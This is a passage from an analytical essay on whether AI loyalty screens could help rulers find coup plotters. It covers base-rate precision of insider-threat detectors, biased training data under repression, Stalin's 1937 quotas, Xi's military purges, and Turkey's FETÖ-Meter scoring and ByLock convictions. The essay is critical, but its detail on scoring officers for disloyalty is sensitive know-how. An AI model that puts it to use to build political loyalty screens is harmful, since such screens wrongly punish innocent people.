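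*A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) used CERT, a widely studied dataset that simulates a company's computer logs. Its best system caught 81.4% of the insiders, and 57.6% of the people it flagged were insiders. Researchers usually describe this version of CERT as having 1,000 employees, 70 of them insiders, and the results fit a system that caught 57 of the 70 and wrongly flagged 42 of the other 930. That gives a false positive rate of about 4.5% and a likelihood ratio of 18, the same as the invented screen for the officer corps. So the invented screen's accuracy is realistic, at least for simulated employees. But the 57.6% depends on insiders making up 7% of the employees. With one plotter per 1,000 people, it would fall to 1.8%.

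| Test | Base rate in the test | Result | Precision at 1 plotter per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies in text (Loconte and colleagues) | 50% | 74.4% accurate | 0.3% |
| Synthetic logs, GPT-4o | 1% | 4 of 4 caught, 44.5% false positives | 0.2% |
| Synthetic logs, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1% | 4 of 4 caught, about 10% false positives | 1% |
| Simulated company (*A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework*) | 7% | 81% caught, about 4.5% false positives | 1.8% |

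The last column assumes the error rates would carry over to an officer corps, which is optimistic. In the work Loconte and colleagues pooled, accuracy fell by an average of 4.7 percentage points when researchers tested a model on a different dataset from the one it had trained on. The simulated insiders also acted out scripted behavior, such as logging in at odd hours, whereas a real plotter can avoid work computers altogether.

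Summary scores can hide the false positive rate, which matters most. *OrgForge-IT* (2026), another synthetic test of insider-threat detection, has 2,904 records, 96.4% of which are noise. Some models had the same F1 score (a single number that combines precision and sensitivity), but their false positive rates differed so much that only some would be usable in practice.

The evidence on hidden attitudes is weaker. *Scalable and Ethical Insider Threat Detection* (2025) had language models rate the sentiment of job reviews, as a possible sign of insider threat, and compared their ratings with people's. The models and people disagreed widely on only 5 of 385 reviews. That shows a model can judge the tone of a complaint about as well as a person can, but not that either can tell which unhappy employee is dangerous.

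### Training on a security service's files

In all of these tests, the researchers knew who the insiders were because they had scripted them. A ruler who wants to train or check a loyalty screen has no equivalent record of who was truly disloyal.

Even researchers who study lying struggle to find statements they can check. Loconte and colleagues found that only about 12% of the reports they reviewed used statements whose truth someone could verify. The labels in one widely reused set of court transcripts come from trial outcomes, so software trained on them learns to predict what courts believe. Another set, used in about a quarter of the reports, pairs TripAdvisor hotel reviews with fake ones by paid writers, and a model may learn to tell the two sources apart instead of spotting lies.

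A security service's files would probably be worse training data. If it trained software on forced confessions like those of 1937, the software would learn to treat knowing an arrested person as a sign of treason. It could then predict new confessions very accurately, because the interrogators would keep extracting them. If a ruler used the 5,085 names from the first purge as examples of disloyalty, 98% of them would be loyal officers. The software would learn to reproduce the earlier screen, including its mistakes, and might seem to confirm those mistakes.

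Researchers usually train such software on data in which threats are deliberately made more common than they are in reality. *DMFI* (2025), an insider-threat study on the CERT data, limited the harmless sessions to 20,000 in training so that they wouldn't swamp the few malicious ones. This helps the model learn, but without a correction, its scores will tend to overstate how likely each person is to be a threat. The correction requires the true rate of disloyalty, which is unknown for an officer corps.

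The officials who supply the data have reasons to distort it. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect local officials to suppress alerts when leaders want stability and to inflate them when leaders want vigilance. A colonel rating his majors' loyalty has similar incentives, since reporting many traitors makes him look careless and reporting none makes him look soft.

Anyone who knows what the screen looks for will also change their behaviour. Anastasopoulos and Lian mention people who use coded language, leave their phones at home or go back to talking in person. Loyal officers who fear being wrongly flagged do these things too, so the ruler learns very little from a phone left at home. He could keep the signals secret, but officers would work some of them out from who disappeared.

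### Whether repression spoils the data

Some political scientists think this problem is built into authoritarian rule. *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argued against the idea that AI would let dictators know their own societies. Farrell (2023) summarises the argument in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, saying that officials whose careers depend on data will falsify it and that machine learning can't fix that. Authoritarian states also have fewer critics who can point out when a biased system is reinforcing its own errors. Farrell calls the essay's arguments "plausibility claims".

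According to Farrell, the political scientist Eddie Yang approximated how censors train their software by scoring 10 million posts from the Chinese social media site Weibo with a real political sensitivity model from a Chinese social media company. The posts reflected what people dared to write after decades of censorship, so they contained little of the language that censors most need to recognise. Adding more posts of the same kind barely improved the software, but adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where people wrote more freely, improved it significantly.

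In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem" and reports that the software censored less accurately as repression increased, especially during political crises. In *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, he adds that better algorithms and more computing power aren't enough to solve it. He studied public posts by ordinary people, but the argument seems even stronger for officers, who have more to lose and know that someone is reading.

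The Twitter result suggests that rulers could get around part of the problem by using foreign data. Yang and Roberts (2023), in *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, warn that data from democracies helps AI that authoritarian states use for repression. A language model trained on large parts of the open internet has already seen a lot of uncensored anger about governments, so a ruler who can get such a model may start with much of the improvement that Yang found. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) makes a similar point about censorship, but notes that foreign posts are only a partial substitute for domestic ones. There is no good foreign substitute for data on plotters, because officers planning a coup don't post about it in free countries either.

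There is also evidence that AI helps authoritarian governments despite bad data. The economist David Yang, in *AI-tocracy*, found that local unrest in China led to more government purchases of facial recognition software, and that more investment in AI reduced later unrest. Cao, Li and Yue (2025) studied automated censorship in a separate paper, also titled *AI-tocracy*. They found that the software's decisions differed notably from those of human censors, and concluded that its main strength was profiling users on a large scale.

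These findings contradict Eddie Yang's less than they might seem to. Facial recognition identifies who was in the square, and people can't censor their faces as easily as their words. A ruler who already suspects a general can use the same tools to find out whom he met last week. But a loyalty screen has to work out what officers think before any of them has acted, and the software would have to learn this from people who have spent their careers hiding what they think.

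## What purges cost rulers in the Soviet Union and China

In the summer of 1937, Stalin's secret police made little effort to find out what their suspects thought. They had quotas for how many people to shoot and how many to imprison, and they looked for enough people to fill them. Few rulers who accepted wrongful purges left such detailed records, so the Great Terror is a good case for checking whether the risk of punishing innocent people restrained Stalin, and whether doing so harmed him later.

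### Numbers before names

On 3 July 1937, Stalin sent regional party secretaries a telegram, quoted by Gregory and colleagues, about criminals and returning kulaks (richer peasants whom the state had deported or imprisoned a few years earlier). The regions were to shoot the most hostile at once and report "within five days" how many people they would shoot and how many they would deport. On 30 July, the NKVD chief, Nikolai Yezhov, issued Order 00447, which set limits for 65 regions on how many people to shoot and how many to imprison for eight to ten years. Yezhov's *Operational Order* (1937) gives the Moscow region limits of 5,000 people to shoot and 30,000 to imprison.

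The national limits came to 75,950 executions and 193,000 prison terms, and the police had four months to reach them. Gregory calculates in *Lenin's Brain* that this meant 883 executions per working day.

With a loyalty screen, the number of people purged depends on the cutoff, but with a quota the ruler chooses the number before anyone looks at the evidence, and the police find the names. Suppose the ruler with 100,000 officers, 100 of them plotters, tells his police to remove 5,000. Even if they could recognise every plotter, they would have to remove 4,900 loyal officers to meet the quota. With the screen that catches 90% of plotters and flags 5% of loyal officers, they would remove about 4,910 loyal officers, so perfect detection would spare only about ten.

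Better information reduces wrongful purges only if the ruler uses it to decide how many people to purge. In Gregory and colleagues' model of Stalin's terror, the dictator does this because he removes just enough people to be safe. The NKVD did use some information to set its numbers. Regional police kept registers of suspects, and a telegram in Bukovsky Archive's *Great Terror in Gorky Region* (2016) mentions up to 9,000 "kulak anti-Soviet elements" registered in one region. But the registers were a very crude screen, since a man could be listed for having once owned too many cows.

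Three-person tribunals called troikas approved the sentences without holding trials. According to NeMoskva (2025), the Leningrad troika handed down 658 death sentences in one day. If its members worked for ten hours, they spent less than a minute on each case. In 1937, 85% of arrests ended in execution or prison, so an innocent suspect had little chance of release.

The regime did more to check for mistakes in 1930, during its campaign against the kulaks, the peasants it classed as rich. The supreme court complained about death sentences without evidence, and the secret police checked tax records when a victim claimed to be poor. In 1937–38, relatives sent the state prosecutor 50,000 to 60,000 letters a month protesting that an arrested person was innocent. Gregory and colleagues found no commission set up to assess these letters, and even top officials could do little to help. Molotov, Stalin's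 deputy, could not save his children's teacher.

Moscow set no numerical limits for the campaigns against ethnic minorities, yet only 390 of the 4,142 people (9%) whom the Perm police arrested in their operation against Germans were German. Pressure to make arrests seems to have been enough to cause this kind of error without a formal quota.

### Who raised the numbers

The four-month operation lasted until November 1938, and the limits kept rising. Gregory and colleagues reproduce a count of who approved the increases.

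| | Executions | Prison terms |
|---|---|---|
| Limits in the order of July 1937 | 75,950 | 193,000 |
| Increases approved by the Politburo | 150,500 | 33,250 |
| Increases approved by the NKVD alone | 129,655 | 170,960 |
| Total approved | 356,105 | 397,210 |
| Sentences passed | 386,798 | 380,599 |

The troikas ordered about five times as many executions and twice as many prison terms as the original limits allowed. There were about 31,000 more executions than all known approvals covered.

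On one reading of these figures, the Terror was calculated policy. That reading fits Harrison's picture of a cautious dictator who errs on the side of suspicion, and plenty of evidence shows that Stalin was in charge. He met Yezhov 15 times between 4 and 29 July 1937. He skipped his usual long holiday in the south to follow the operation from Moscow. When the NKVD chief of Western Siberia offered to shoot 10,924 people, Moscow gave him a limit of 5,000. In November 1938, Stalin ended the mass operations with a single decree.

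On the other reading, local officials competing to look zealous drove much of the killing, often on bad information. The chairman of the Omsk troika asked for higher limits on 1 August 1937, four days before the operation was due to start. NeMoskva reports that he already had more than 3,000 people under arrest and boasted of a "Stakhanovite" pace, a term named after a miner famous for beating his production target. In February 1938, the party secretary of the Gorky region asked to shoot another 3,000 people and send 2,000 more to the camps. *Regional influences on the formulation and implementation of NKVD Order 00447* finds that the regions influenced the choice of target groups, the size of the initial limits and the extension of the deadline, and that some of the terror was unauthorised.

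The 300,000 or so sentences that only the NKVD approved could be evidence of either central direction or local zeal, because nobody knows whether Yezhov's office or regional offices approved them. But Stalin knew how to stop local officials from asking for more victims. When regions such as the Urals wanted higher limits in 1930, the Politburo refused. In 1937, Yezhov's order forbade regional chiefs to exceed their limits without permission but invited them to apply for increases, and Moscow approved many. Local zeal probably explains why particular people died in Omsk or Gorky. The total looks more like Stalin's choice, because for more than a year he left in place a system that encouraged officials to ask for more.

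Harming innocent people doesn't seem to have held Stalin back. *Fighting for Tyranny* (Rozenas, Talibova and Zhukov, 2022), drawing on historians of the NKVD, describes practical limits, such as paying to transport prisoners to the camps and finding somewhere to bury the dead. Transport had also held back the 1930 campaign, when the police deported about 99,500 families instead of the planned 154,000. Gregory and colleagues add that because some sentences were approved only within the NKVD, Stalin could later blame Yezhov for the excesses, so the wrongful arrests were even of some use to him.

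The Soviet economy lost managers it needed. In 19 districts of the Kama region, 168 enterprise directors, 47 directors of tractor stations and 14 state farm managers had lost their posts by early 1939, mostly through arrest. Only seven of those who held such jobs when the mass operations began still had them. These figures don't show how much output fell, and Stalin had plenty of young graduates to promote, but districts that replaced nearly all their managers in about 18 months must have lost some of what those managers knew.

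### The Red Army after the purge

Stalin purged the army's officers in the same years. According to the Soviet personnel reports that historians usually cite, the army discharged about 35,000 officers in 1937 and 1938. The police arrested roughly 9,500 of them, and the army had taken back about 11,000 by 1940. The 35,000 includes men dismissed for drunkenness or ill health as well as political cases.

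The army reinstated nearly a third of the officers it had discharged, which provides a rare official measure of false positives. It had either judged those discharges mistaken or needed the men back. The true share of loyal officers was probably much higher, since the army could not reinstate men whom the police had shot.

Germany invaded in June 1941, and the Red Army did very badly at first. Half of its losses in the first year were soldiers who were captured or went missing. Rozenas and colleagues attribute the early defeats to the officer purges, politicised decisions and chronic mismanagement. That is a common view, but nobody can tell from one war how much each cause mattered. The army was also growing fast before the invasion and would have been short of experienced officers even without a purge. Harrison counts Stalin's misjudgement of the German threat among his worst mistakes, and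 thinks Stalin feared enemies at home too much and Germany too little.

The evidence about how terror affected ordinary soldiers is better. Rozenas and colleagues linked the wartime records of about 11.6 million soldiers to secret police files on more than two million pre-war arrests. They measured each soldier's exposure to repression by the number of arrests within 10 km of his birthplace. This measure is rough, since some men had moved away before the arrests, and only about half of the soldiers joined up within 100 km of their birthplace.

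Stalin's police did not choose places at random, so simply comparing heavily and lightly repressed regions would mislead. Rozenas and colleagues therefore compared soldiers born in the same 25 km by 25 km square, where the exact location of arrests looked largely arbitrary. They also compared soldiers born on opposite sides of regional borders, where a harsher police chief on one side could mean many more arrests in otherwise similar villages. The state had redrawn these borders shortly before the Terror, so the villages had had little time to develop differences for other reasons.

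With both methods, soldiers from places with more arrests were more likely to be killed or wounded in action. They were less likely to desert, surrender, go missing or disobey orders, but they also won fewer medals for bravery.

Rozenas and colleagues explain this with a model in which repression makes a soldier less willing to fight for the state and more afraid of what it will do if he doesn't. Let w be the effort he would make by his own choice, T the effort his commander orders and r the repression he has seen. Let b measure how much repression embitters him and d how much it frightens him. A soldier who would fall short of the order then makes an effort of

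effort = (w + r(dT − b)) / (1 + dr)

A soldier keen enough to exceed the order even after repression has embittered him has no punishment to fear, so his effort is w − br. Repression pushes everyone's effort towards the level ordered. Suppose the order is 10 and r, b and d are all 1. Repression then raises the effort of a reluctant soldier with w = 4 from 4 to 6.5, and lowers that of a keen one with w = 12 from 12 to 11.

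The result is mixed for a ruler. Fewer soldiers desert, even from villages where the police arrested people more or less arbitrarily, which counts against the idea that wrongful arrests turn survivors into enemies. But fewer soldiers storm a position without being told to, and more soldiers die. These soldiers were also choosing under extreme threats. From August 1941, a soldier who surrendered put his family at risk of arrest, and from July 1942 the army placed units behind the front to detain or shoot men who retreated.

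The study also can't show what the Terror did to the army as a whole, because all of these soldiers served the same regime under commanders who had survived the same purge. If losing experienced generals made every unit fight worse, comparing soldiers from neighbouring villages would not detect it. Medals are an imperfect measure of initiative because officers may have passed over men from suspect districts. Rozenas and colleagues found no sign that such men missed promotions or went to more dangerous units, but they could not rule out discrimination entirely.

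Fear did not keep everyone loyal. *What Are We Fighting for?* (2014) describes soldiers in Ukraine who deserted in 1941, reasoning that the Bolsheviks had "sucked our blood for twenty-five years". In the borderlands that Stalin had annexed in 1939–40, local people welcomed the Germans with bread and salt. *Fratricidal Coercion in Modern War* cites research by the political scientist Jason Lyall, who found that states that had discriminated more against ethnic minorities before a war did worse in battle. Because this research compares whole countries, it can detect damage that a comparison within one army would miss, but those countries may also differ in many other ways.

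Stalin's position was probably weakest in the first weeks of the German invasion, when he is said to have expected his Politburo colleagues to dismiss him. They didn't, and by then they had seen what happened to people he suspected. Of the 1,966 delegates to the party congress of 1934, the police had arrested 1,108 and shot 848. Harrison thinks that loyalty, national feeling and harsh discipline also helped to carry the country through four years of war, as did the fact that Germany offered Soviet soldiers very little reason to change sides.

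### Xi Jinping's generals

China's leader, Xi Jinping, has been removing senior officers on a scale that would be hard to justify with any loyalty screen discussed so far. Lendon and McCarthy (2026), in *Scale of Xi’s military purges could hinder China’s ability to fight*, report a February count by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. By that count, Xi had officially purged 36 generals and lieutenant generals since 2022, and another 65 officers were missing or possibly purged. These 101 cases affected 52% of the 176 top posts in the People's Liberation Army, as some posts lost more than one holder. The 65 unannounced cases are inferred from officers' absence from public view, so the true number of purges could be lower.

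The purge has continued since then. In August, the state removed Zhang Youxia, the top general, from the Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the armed forces. In September, The Straits Times' *China’s purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026) reported that the party had expelled him and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff. The party's Central Committee met in late October, and Mint's *Who is Zhang Shengmin?* reports that 34 of its full and alternate members, military and civilian, received disciplinary penalties. Only 162 of its 205 full members attended. By early November, according to The Rio Times' *China’s Military Purge Explained for US Readers* (2026), two of the commission's seven seats were filled, one by Xi and the other by Zhang Shengmin, who ran the military's anti-corruption inspections.

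Nobody outside the leadership can say how many of these officers were disloyal. The usual charge is corruption, which seems to be common in the Chinese military. A charge that fits many officers is very convenient for a ruler, who can choose which ones to investigate. If half of all generals have taken bribes, a thorough investigation of any general will often find real wrongdoing. The charge may then be accurate in most cases but almost useless for identifying who would join a plot.

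Xi had also chosen many of these men himself. The New York Times' *China's disappearing generals show Xi Jinping's deepening grip on military* (2026) describes the high command of March 2023 as hand-picked loyalists. At least 30 generals and admirals ran specialised departments and regional commands that year. Nearly all of them are now gone, as are many of their replacements. Unless dozens of them changed sides within three years, Xi was wrong about many of them either when he promoted them or when he purged them. He had their personnel files and had known some of them for decades, so software reading the same files would probably not do much better.

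Analysts in 2026 mostly expect the purge to weaken the army for some years. The CSIS count included 56 deputy commanders of China's regional commands, whose removal cut the pool of candidates to lead those commands by more than a third. Bonny Lin, who co-wrote the report, notes that the military took 19 and 12 days to begin two exercises around Taiwan in 2025, compared with four days in 2024. Three exercises are too few to prove much, and the delays could have had other causes. Her colleague Brian Hart argues in The Cipher Brief's *China’s Military Purges Were Larger Than We Thought* that no leader would want to start a war after losing half of his commanders. Even the army's newspaper has admitted to "short-term hardships and pain".

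CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026) reported in August that new full generals had filled some of the gaps by taking over key commands, although acting or unconfirmed officers seemed to hold many other senior posts. A weaker army is not necessarily more peaceful. Newsmax's *China's Xi Purges Almost Entire Military Command* (2026) summarises a Foreign Affairs article that described the purge as a sign of Xi's impatience for an army he can trust, and warned against assuming that it rules out a war over Taiwan. It also relays the Financial Times' worry that frightened subordinates won't bring Xi bad news. Mao had that problem with harvest figures, and a commander who overstates his brigade's readiness could do similar harm.

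Few of these analysts think the purge has weakened Xi's hold on power. The New York Times calls it a demonstration of his "extraordinary power", and observers widely expect him to seek a fourth term as party leader in 2027.

### Rulers who fell are missing from the comparison

Stalin held power until he died in 1953, and Xi still holds it. In both countries, the visible damage was to the performance of the army or the economy, which affected the ruler only indirectly. Stalin came closest to suffering personally from his purges in 1941, when the German invasion exposed his army's weakness.

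But two rulers who survived can't show that such purges are safe for rulers in general. Historians study large purges, and a ruler has to stay in power long enough to carry one out. Suppose ten rulers start a mass purge and three fall in the first week, before removing more than a few people. Historians would record seven great purges, all by rulers who survived them, and three coups. Nawaz Sharif lost power in Pakistan within 17 hours of dismissing his army chief, and nobody can know whether he would have gone on to purge thousands of officers.

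Stalin also waited until he was strong. Gregory and colleagues judge that in 1930 he lacked the political strength to kill his opponents in the party. By 1937, the Politburo had stopped holding formal meetings and he controlled the army and the secret police. Xi had been in power for about a decade when the current wave of removals began. This fits Sudduth's finding that rulers tend to purge when the risk of a coup is low, so we can infer little from Stalin's and Xi's survival about a ruler who starts from a weaker position.

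A fairer test would include every ruler who began a purge, however it ended. Bove and Rivera's study of 114 autocracies comes closer to that than a comparison of two famous cases, and it found more coups where there were more purges. The Chinese case is also unfinished, because Xi's army has not yet had to fight. Stalin's army faced its hardest test nearly three years after the Terror ended.

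## How Turkey and Xinjiang acted on algorithmic flags

Turkey and the Chinese region of Xinjiang acted on automated flags on a large scale. Stalin's police had no software, and as far as outsiders know, Xi's inspectors didn't pick generals by algorithm. After the failed coup of July 2016, the Turkish navy scored officers with a spreadsheet, and Turkish courts convicted thousands of people of terrorism for using a messaging app. In 2017, officials in Xinjiang interned people whom a police data platform had listed as suspicious. These systems seem to have run on fairly simple rules and were much cruder than current AI. Officials noticed some of the mistakes, and there is evidence of how they responded.

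### A spreadsheet for finding Gülen's followers

The Turkish government blamed the coup attempt on followers of the preacher Fethullah Gülen. It calls his movement the Fethullahist Terrorist Organisation, or FETÖ, and the movement denies any part in the attempt. To find hidden followers in the armed forces, the navy's head of personnel, Rear Admiral Cihat Yaycı, designed an Excel scoring system that became known as the FETÖ-Meter. In *Algorithmic persecution in Turkey's post-coup crackdown*, Turkut and Yıldız (2021) reconstructed the system from Yaycı's interviews, Turkish news reports and a points card that the pro-government journalist Nedim Şener published in 2018. Yaycı confirmed that the card was genuine.

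The office that ran the system opened on 11 September 2016. Yaycı said it needed only a written request to get data from other institutions. It collected data from 16 ministries and 25 other public bodies, and had 19 million lines of banking data and the phone and internet records of about a million mobile numbers. The state news agency reported that the office had profiled at least 810,000 people. The armed forces had about 570,000 members, so the total presumably includes retired officers and the relatives whose records counted towards an officer's score. According to a 2018 news report that Turkut and Yıldız cite, the office linked about 4,500 officers to Gülen.

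Şener's card has 58 main criteria and more than 200 sub-criteria. The state news agency reported 70 and 249, and Yaycı said 97 and about 290. The system started with 29 main criteria and grew, so the counts may differ because they come from different dates. The table shows some of the criteria on Şener's card.

| What the card counted against an officer | Points |
|---|---|
| Using or downloading the messaging app ByLock | 4.0 |
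| Donating to an institution that the government later closed by decree | 3.0 |
| Taking part in the coup attempt, or being suspected of it | 1.8 to 3.0 |
| A relative whom the government had dismissed by decree | 0.05 to 2.5 |
| Marks in foreign-language exams that went up and down | 0.8 to 1.5 |
| High evaluations from superiors | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Asking to retire or resign between July 2016 and March 2017 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
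| A post as military attaché, with NATO or elsewhere abroad | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| Divorce in 2015 or 2016 | 0.15 |
| Marriage after a very short engagement, or none | 0.05 |

An officer who scored less than 1 point went on a monitoring list. A score between 1 and 2 led to a thorough investigation, between 2 and 3 to suspension or dismissal, and 3 or more to dismissal. According to Şener, it was almost impossible to score zero, and even an officer who did was investigated as a suspect.

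The Turkish navy's screening gave more weight to downloading ByLock than to taking part in the coup attempt, and it gave a donation the same weight as taking part. The navy was looking for followers of Gülen, whether or not they had done anything against the government.

An officer could also collect points by being good at his job. Take a man with top marks from the academy (up to 0.2), an early promotion (0.3), excellent evaluations (0.6), a spell as a senior commander's aide (0.4), a job at a military school (0.6) and a NATO post (0.3). At the maximum for each, he has 2.4 points, enough for suspension or dismissal. Training as a general staff officer could add 0.7 and take him past 3. At the minimum for each, the same career comes to 0.9, and the navy only monitors him. (This assumes that the office simply added up the points. It must have capped the total somehow, because the maximums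 on the card come to far more than ten, which Yaycı gave as the highest score.)

Success may have been some evidence of allegiance to the movement, though weak. Prosecutors in the case behind the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Yasak v. Türkiye* (2026) alleged that the movement helped candidates pass civil-service exams by giving them information beforehand. An officer whose commanders were followers might also owe them his good evaluations. But the same people tend to get top marks, good evaluations and early promotion, and the card scored each of these as separate evidence.

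The family criteria allowed one mistaken dismissal to cause others. A relative's dismissal by decree could add 2.5 points to an officer's card, enough for him to lose his post with almost nothing else on it. If the relative had been dismissed wrongly, the officer's dismissal would also be a mistake, and it could then count against his other relatives. The card covered relatives to the third degree and "all other relatives", so one error could spread widely through a military family.

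### How many people the armed forces dismissed

The usual totals for Turkey's military dismissals differ by thousands, mostly because they cover different things. Emergency decrees removed 13,682 members of the armed forces between 2016 and 2018. A count from October 2020, which includes dismissals by other means, is 20,311. In April 2021, the defence minister said that 21,650 had been dismissed since the coup attempt and that another 3,157 cases were under way.

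Turkut and Yıldız attribute all 20,311 dismissals to the FETÖ-Meter but give no source, and one of their footnotes says that the land forces used a different system, called SORI. The number of people who lost their posts because of a FETÖ-Meter score is therefore unknown. In some cases, commanders may have used the score only to justify a decision they had already made. Yaycı said that he had started work on the system seven or eight years before the coup attempt, and a former member of his office told Turkut and Yıldız that it was built on existing lists.

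The General Staff counted 8,651 soldiers in the coup attempt. Even if the armed forces later dismissed every one of them, about 13,000 of the 21,650 people dismissed had not taken part, unless the General Staff badly undercounted. Some of them may have known about the plan or would have joined a later one. The government would say it had correctly flagged many of the rest as followers of Gülen, but they had not defected in the sense that matters in a crisis.

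### What ten dismissed officers described

Turkut and Yıldız interviewed ten former members of the armed forces, all from the navy, whom they found through personal contacts. All ten now live in Europe as refugees or asylum seekers. They all deny any connection with Gülen's movement, but they would probably do so even if they had one. The interviews therefore can't show what share of the flags were wrong, though some of the errors the interviewees describe are quite specific.

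The man who had worked in Yaycı's office said that some people on the office's lists were dead. Another officer was among about 2,000 people whom the navy had asked the intelligence service to check for ByLock. The navy filed a criminal complaint before it had an answer, then suspended and dismissed him. The intelligence service later reported finding no trace of the app on his phone. A third officer lost his job over a log that recorded him using ByLock for 96 hours without a break, which an expert witness told the court was impossible. Another was accused of having an account at Bank Asya, a bank linked to the movement. He pointed out that the account supposedly dated from 2017, when the bank had been closed for months.

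Some of the dismissals rested openly on the career criteria. One officer, who had none of the usual links to the movement, said the navy cited his master's degree from Purdue University, his 97.5 out of 100 in an English exam and his time as a military attaché. After the coup attempt, the navy had promoted five of the ten or given them important posts before deciding they were disloyal.

Some officers objected to the criteria. One of the ten attended a six-hour briefing where Yaycı explained them, and a commander told Yaycı that they made no sense. Yaycı replied, by this account, that an officer who said he had met his wife on a bus was certainly lying to hide a marriage that the movement had arranged. By this reasoning, an innocent explanation makes an officer look guiltier. Yaycı held more briefings, and the dismissals continued.

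### Two different mistakes about ByLock

ByLock was an encrypted messaging app that anyone could once download from the Apple and Google app stores. Turkish courts treated it as a private channel for Gülen's movement and, according to Statewatch, accepted its use alone as enough to convict someone of membership in an armed terrorist organisation.

Turkish intelligence broke into the ByLock app's main server, in Lithuania, in early 2016, and began sharing the data with the police and other agencies in May. So the state had information about people it took to be Gülen's followers roughly two months before the coup attempt, but the attempt still happened. This may partly be because the list was so long. The authorities eventually identified around 100,000 users, according to Strasbourg Observers (2023), a blog about human rights law. Even if all 8,651 soldiers in the coup attempt had used ByLock,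 they would have been less than 9% of those users.

A person on the ByLock list could be innocent because he had never used the app, or because he had used it but had nothing to do with the coup attempt.

Turkey admitted that some people flagged as ByLock users had never used the app. Prosecutors reportedly cleared 11,480 people whose phones had been redirected to it without their knowledge. That is about 5% of the 215,000 alleged users in an often-repeated total, or about 11% of the 100,000 whom the authorities identified. These percentages are shares of the people flagged, whereas a false positive rate is the share of non-users who were wrongly flagged. Turkey has tens of millions of phone users, so 11,480 wrong matches would mean a false positive rate of roughly 0.02%, far lower than the 5% assumed for the officer corps. Even allowing for mistakes that nobody admitted, a flag was probably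 good evidence that the person flagged had used the app.

ByLock records were poor evidence of who took part in Turkey's 2016 coup attempt. The courts instead convicted people of membership in an armed terrorist organization and treated use of the app as proof of membership. The European Court of Human Rights rejected this reasoning in *Case of Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023). The government suspended Yalçınkaya, a schoolteacher, a week after the coup attempt. Police arrested him that September after identifying him as a ByLock user, though he said he had never heard of the app. The other evidence against him included a union membership and an account at Bank Asya, which he said he had opened to receive his pay for a school project.

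The judges ruled that Turkish courts had held ByLock users criminally liable in a "virtually automatic manner", without showing that each person knew about the organisation's aims and meant to belong to it. They also criticised the courts for not explaining why the defence couldn't see the raw data from the server. They found punishment without law by 11 votes to 6 and an unfair trial by 16 to 1, according to the court's press release, *Türkiye must address systemic problem of convictions for terrorism offences* (2023). The judges thought the best remedy would be to reopen Yalçınkaya's trial if he asked, and didn't declare him innocent.

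In May 2026 the same court went further in the case of Şaban Yasak, whom a Turkish court had convicted largely on witness statements about his role with the movement's students. The judges found that nobody had established whether he knew that the religious movement had become what the state called a terrorist organisation. Turkey's National Security Council first used that description in May 2016, when intelligence officers already had the ByLock data. Seven judges of the same court had unanimously rejected Yasak's complaint in 2024.

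### Who corrected the mistakes in Turkey

In 2017 the government set up a commission to hear complaints about dismissals and closures under the emergency decrees. By 27 May 2022 it had decided 124,235 of 127,130 applications and accepted 17,265 of them, or 14%, according to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey to end state of emergency commission mandate in early 2023*. Most applicants were civilians, whose dismissals rested on a different list of criteria from the FETÖ-Meter's, so 14% is not the FETÖ-Meter's reinstatement rate. The criteria for civilians included ByLock, Bank Asya, union membership and their children's schools. The commission rejected the applications of all ten naval officers whom Turkut and Yıldız interviewed.

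The acceptance rate rose sharply towards the end. By May 2021 the commission had accepted 14,072 of 115,130 applications, about 12%. Over the next year it accepted 3,193 of another 9,105, about 35%. It may have left doubtful cases until last, in which case many of the people with the best claims waited the longest.

The 14% probably understates wrongful dismissals, because the commission mostly looked at the same evidence again. Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkey's emergency rule commission made more than 50,000 decisions* describes members going through nearly 1,200 files a week, checking for ByLock, Bank Asya, past employers and memberships. This kind of review can find that a bank account never existed, but not that an account was a bad reason to dismiss someone, because it treats the account as a reason. Some applicants also had trouble getting help with an appeal. One of the ten officers said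 the authorities had arrested his lawyer for being associated with his alleged crime.

The European Court of Human Rights did question the criteria, but its ruling in Yalçınkaya's case came seven years after his arrest. Turkey's justice minister called the ruling "unacceptable" (Euronews, 2023). In July 2025 the European court found that Turkish courts had taken the same "categorical approach" to ByLock in 239 more cases. Three judgments that December covered another 2,420 people, or 2,440 according to MLSA's *ECHR finds rights violations in 2,440 ByLock cases*. In a 2026 ruling on 591 people, the European court awarded no compensation and left them to seek retrials in Turkey. Many of these convictions must date from before 2023, so the later judgments don't prove that Turkish courts ignored the Yalçınkaya ruling.

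By July 2026 the European court had found that Turkey violated the rights of 8,056 people in cases arising from the crackdown, according to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *ECtHR found rights violations affecting over 8,000 people in Turkey's post-coup crackdown*. The centre is an advocacy group that opposes the crackdown, and its tally covers unlawful detention and other complaints as well as ByLock. Its *European rights court faults Turkey for unfair trials of 591 people* cites Turkish justice ministry figures showing more than 127,000 people convicted of links to the movement since 2016, with cases still open against 83,404.

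None of this seems to have slowed the purge much. The commission, the prosecutors and the judges could correct a mistake only after the person had lost a job or gone to prison. In 2018, after the first reinstatements, the government extended for another three years its power to dismiss public servants without disciplinary proceedings. Late correction may make a purge easier to start, because a ruler loses less by wrongly removing people if he can take back those he turns out to need. The Red Army reinstated nearly a third of the officers it had discharged in 1937 and 1938. In Turkey the delay hurt the people who had been dismissed, some of whom waited five years for an answer.

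### A week of flags in southern Xinjiang

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform is a police data system in Xinjiang, a region of north-western China where many people are Uyghurs or belong to other Muslim minorities. It flags residents as suspicious and sends their names to local officials to check. It is the clearest case on record of a state acting within days on thousands of automated flags, though it screened a whole population, unlike a loyalty screen that a ruler would use on his officers.

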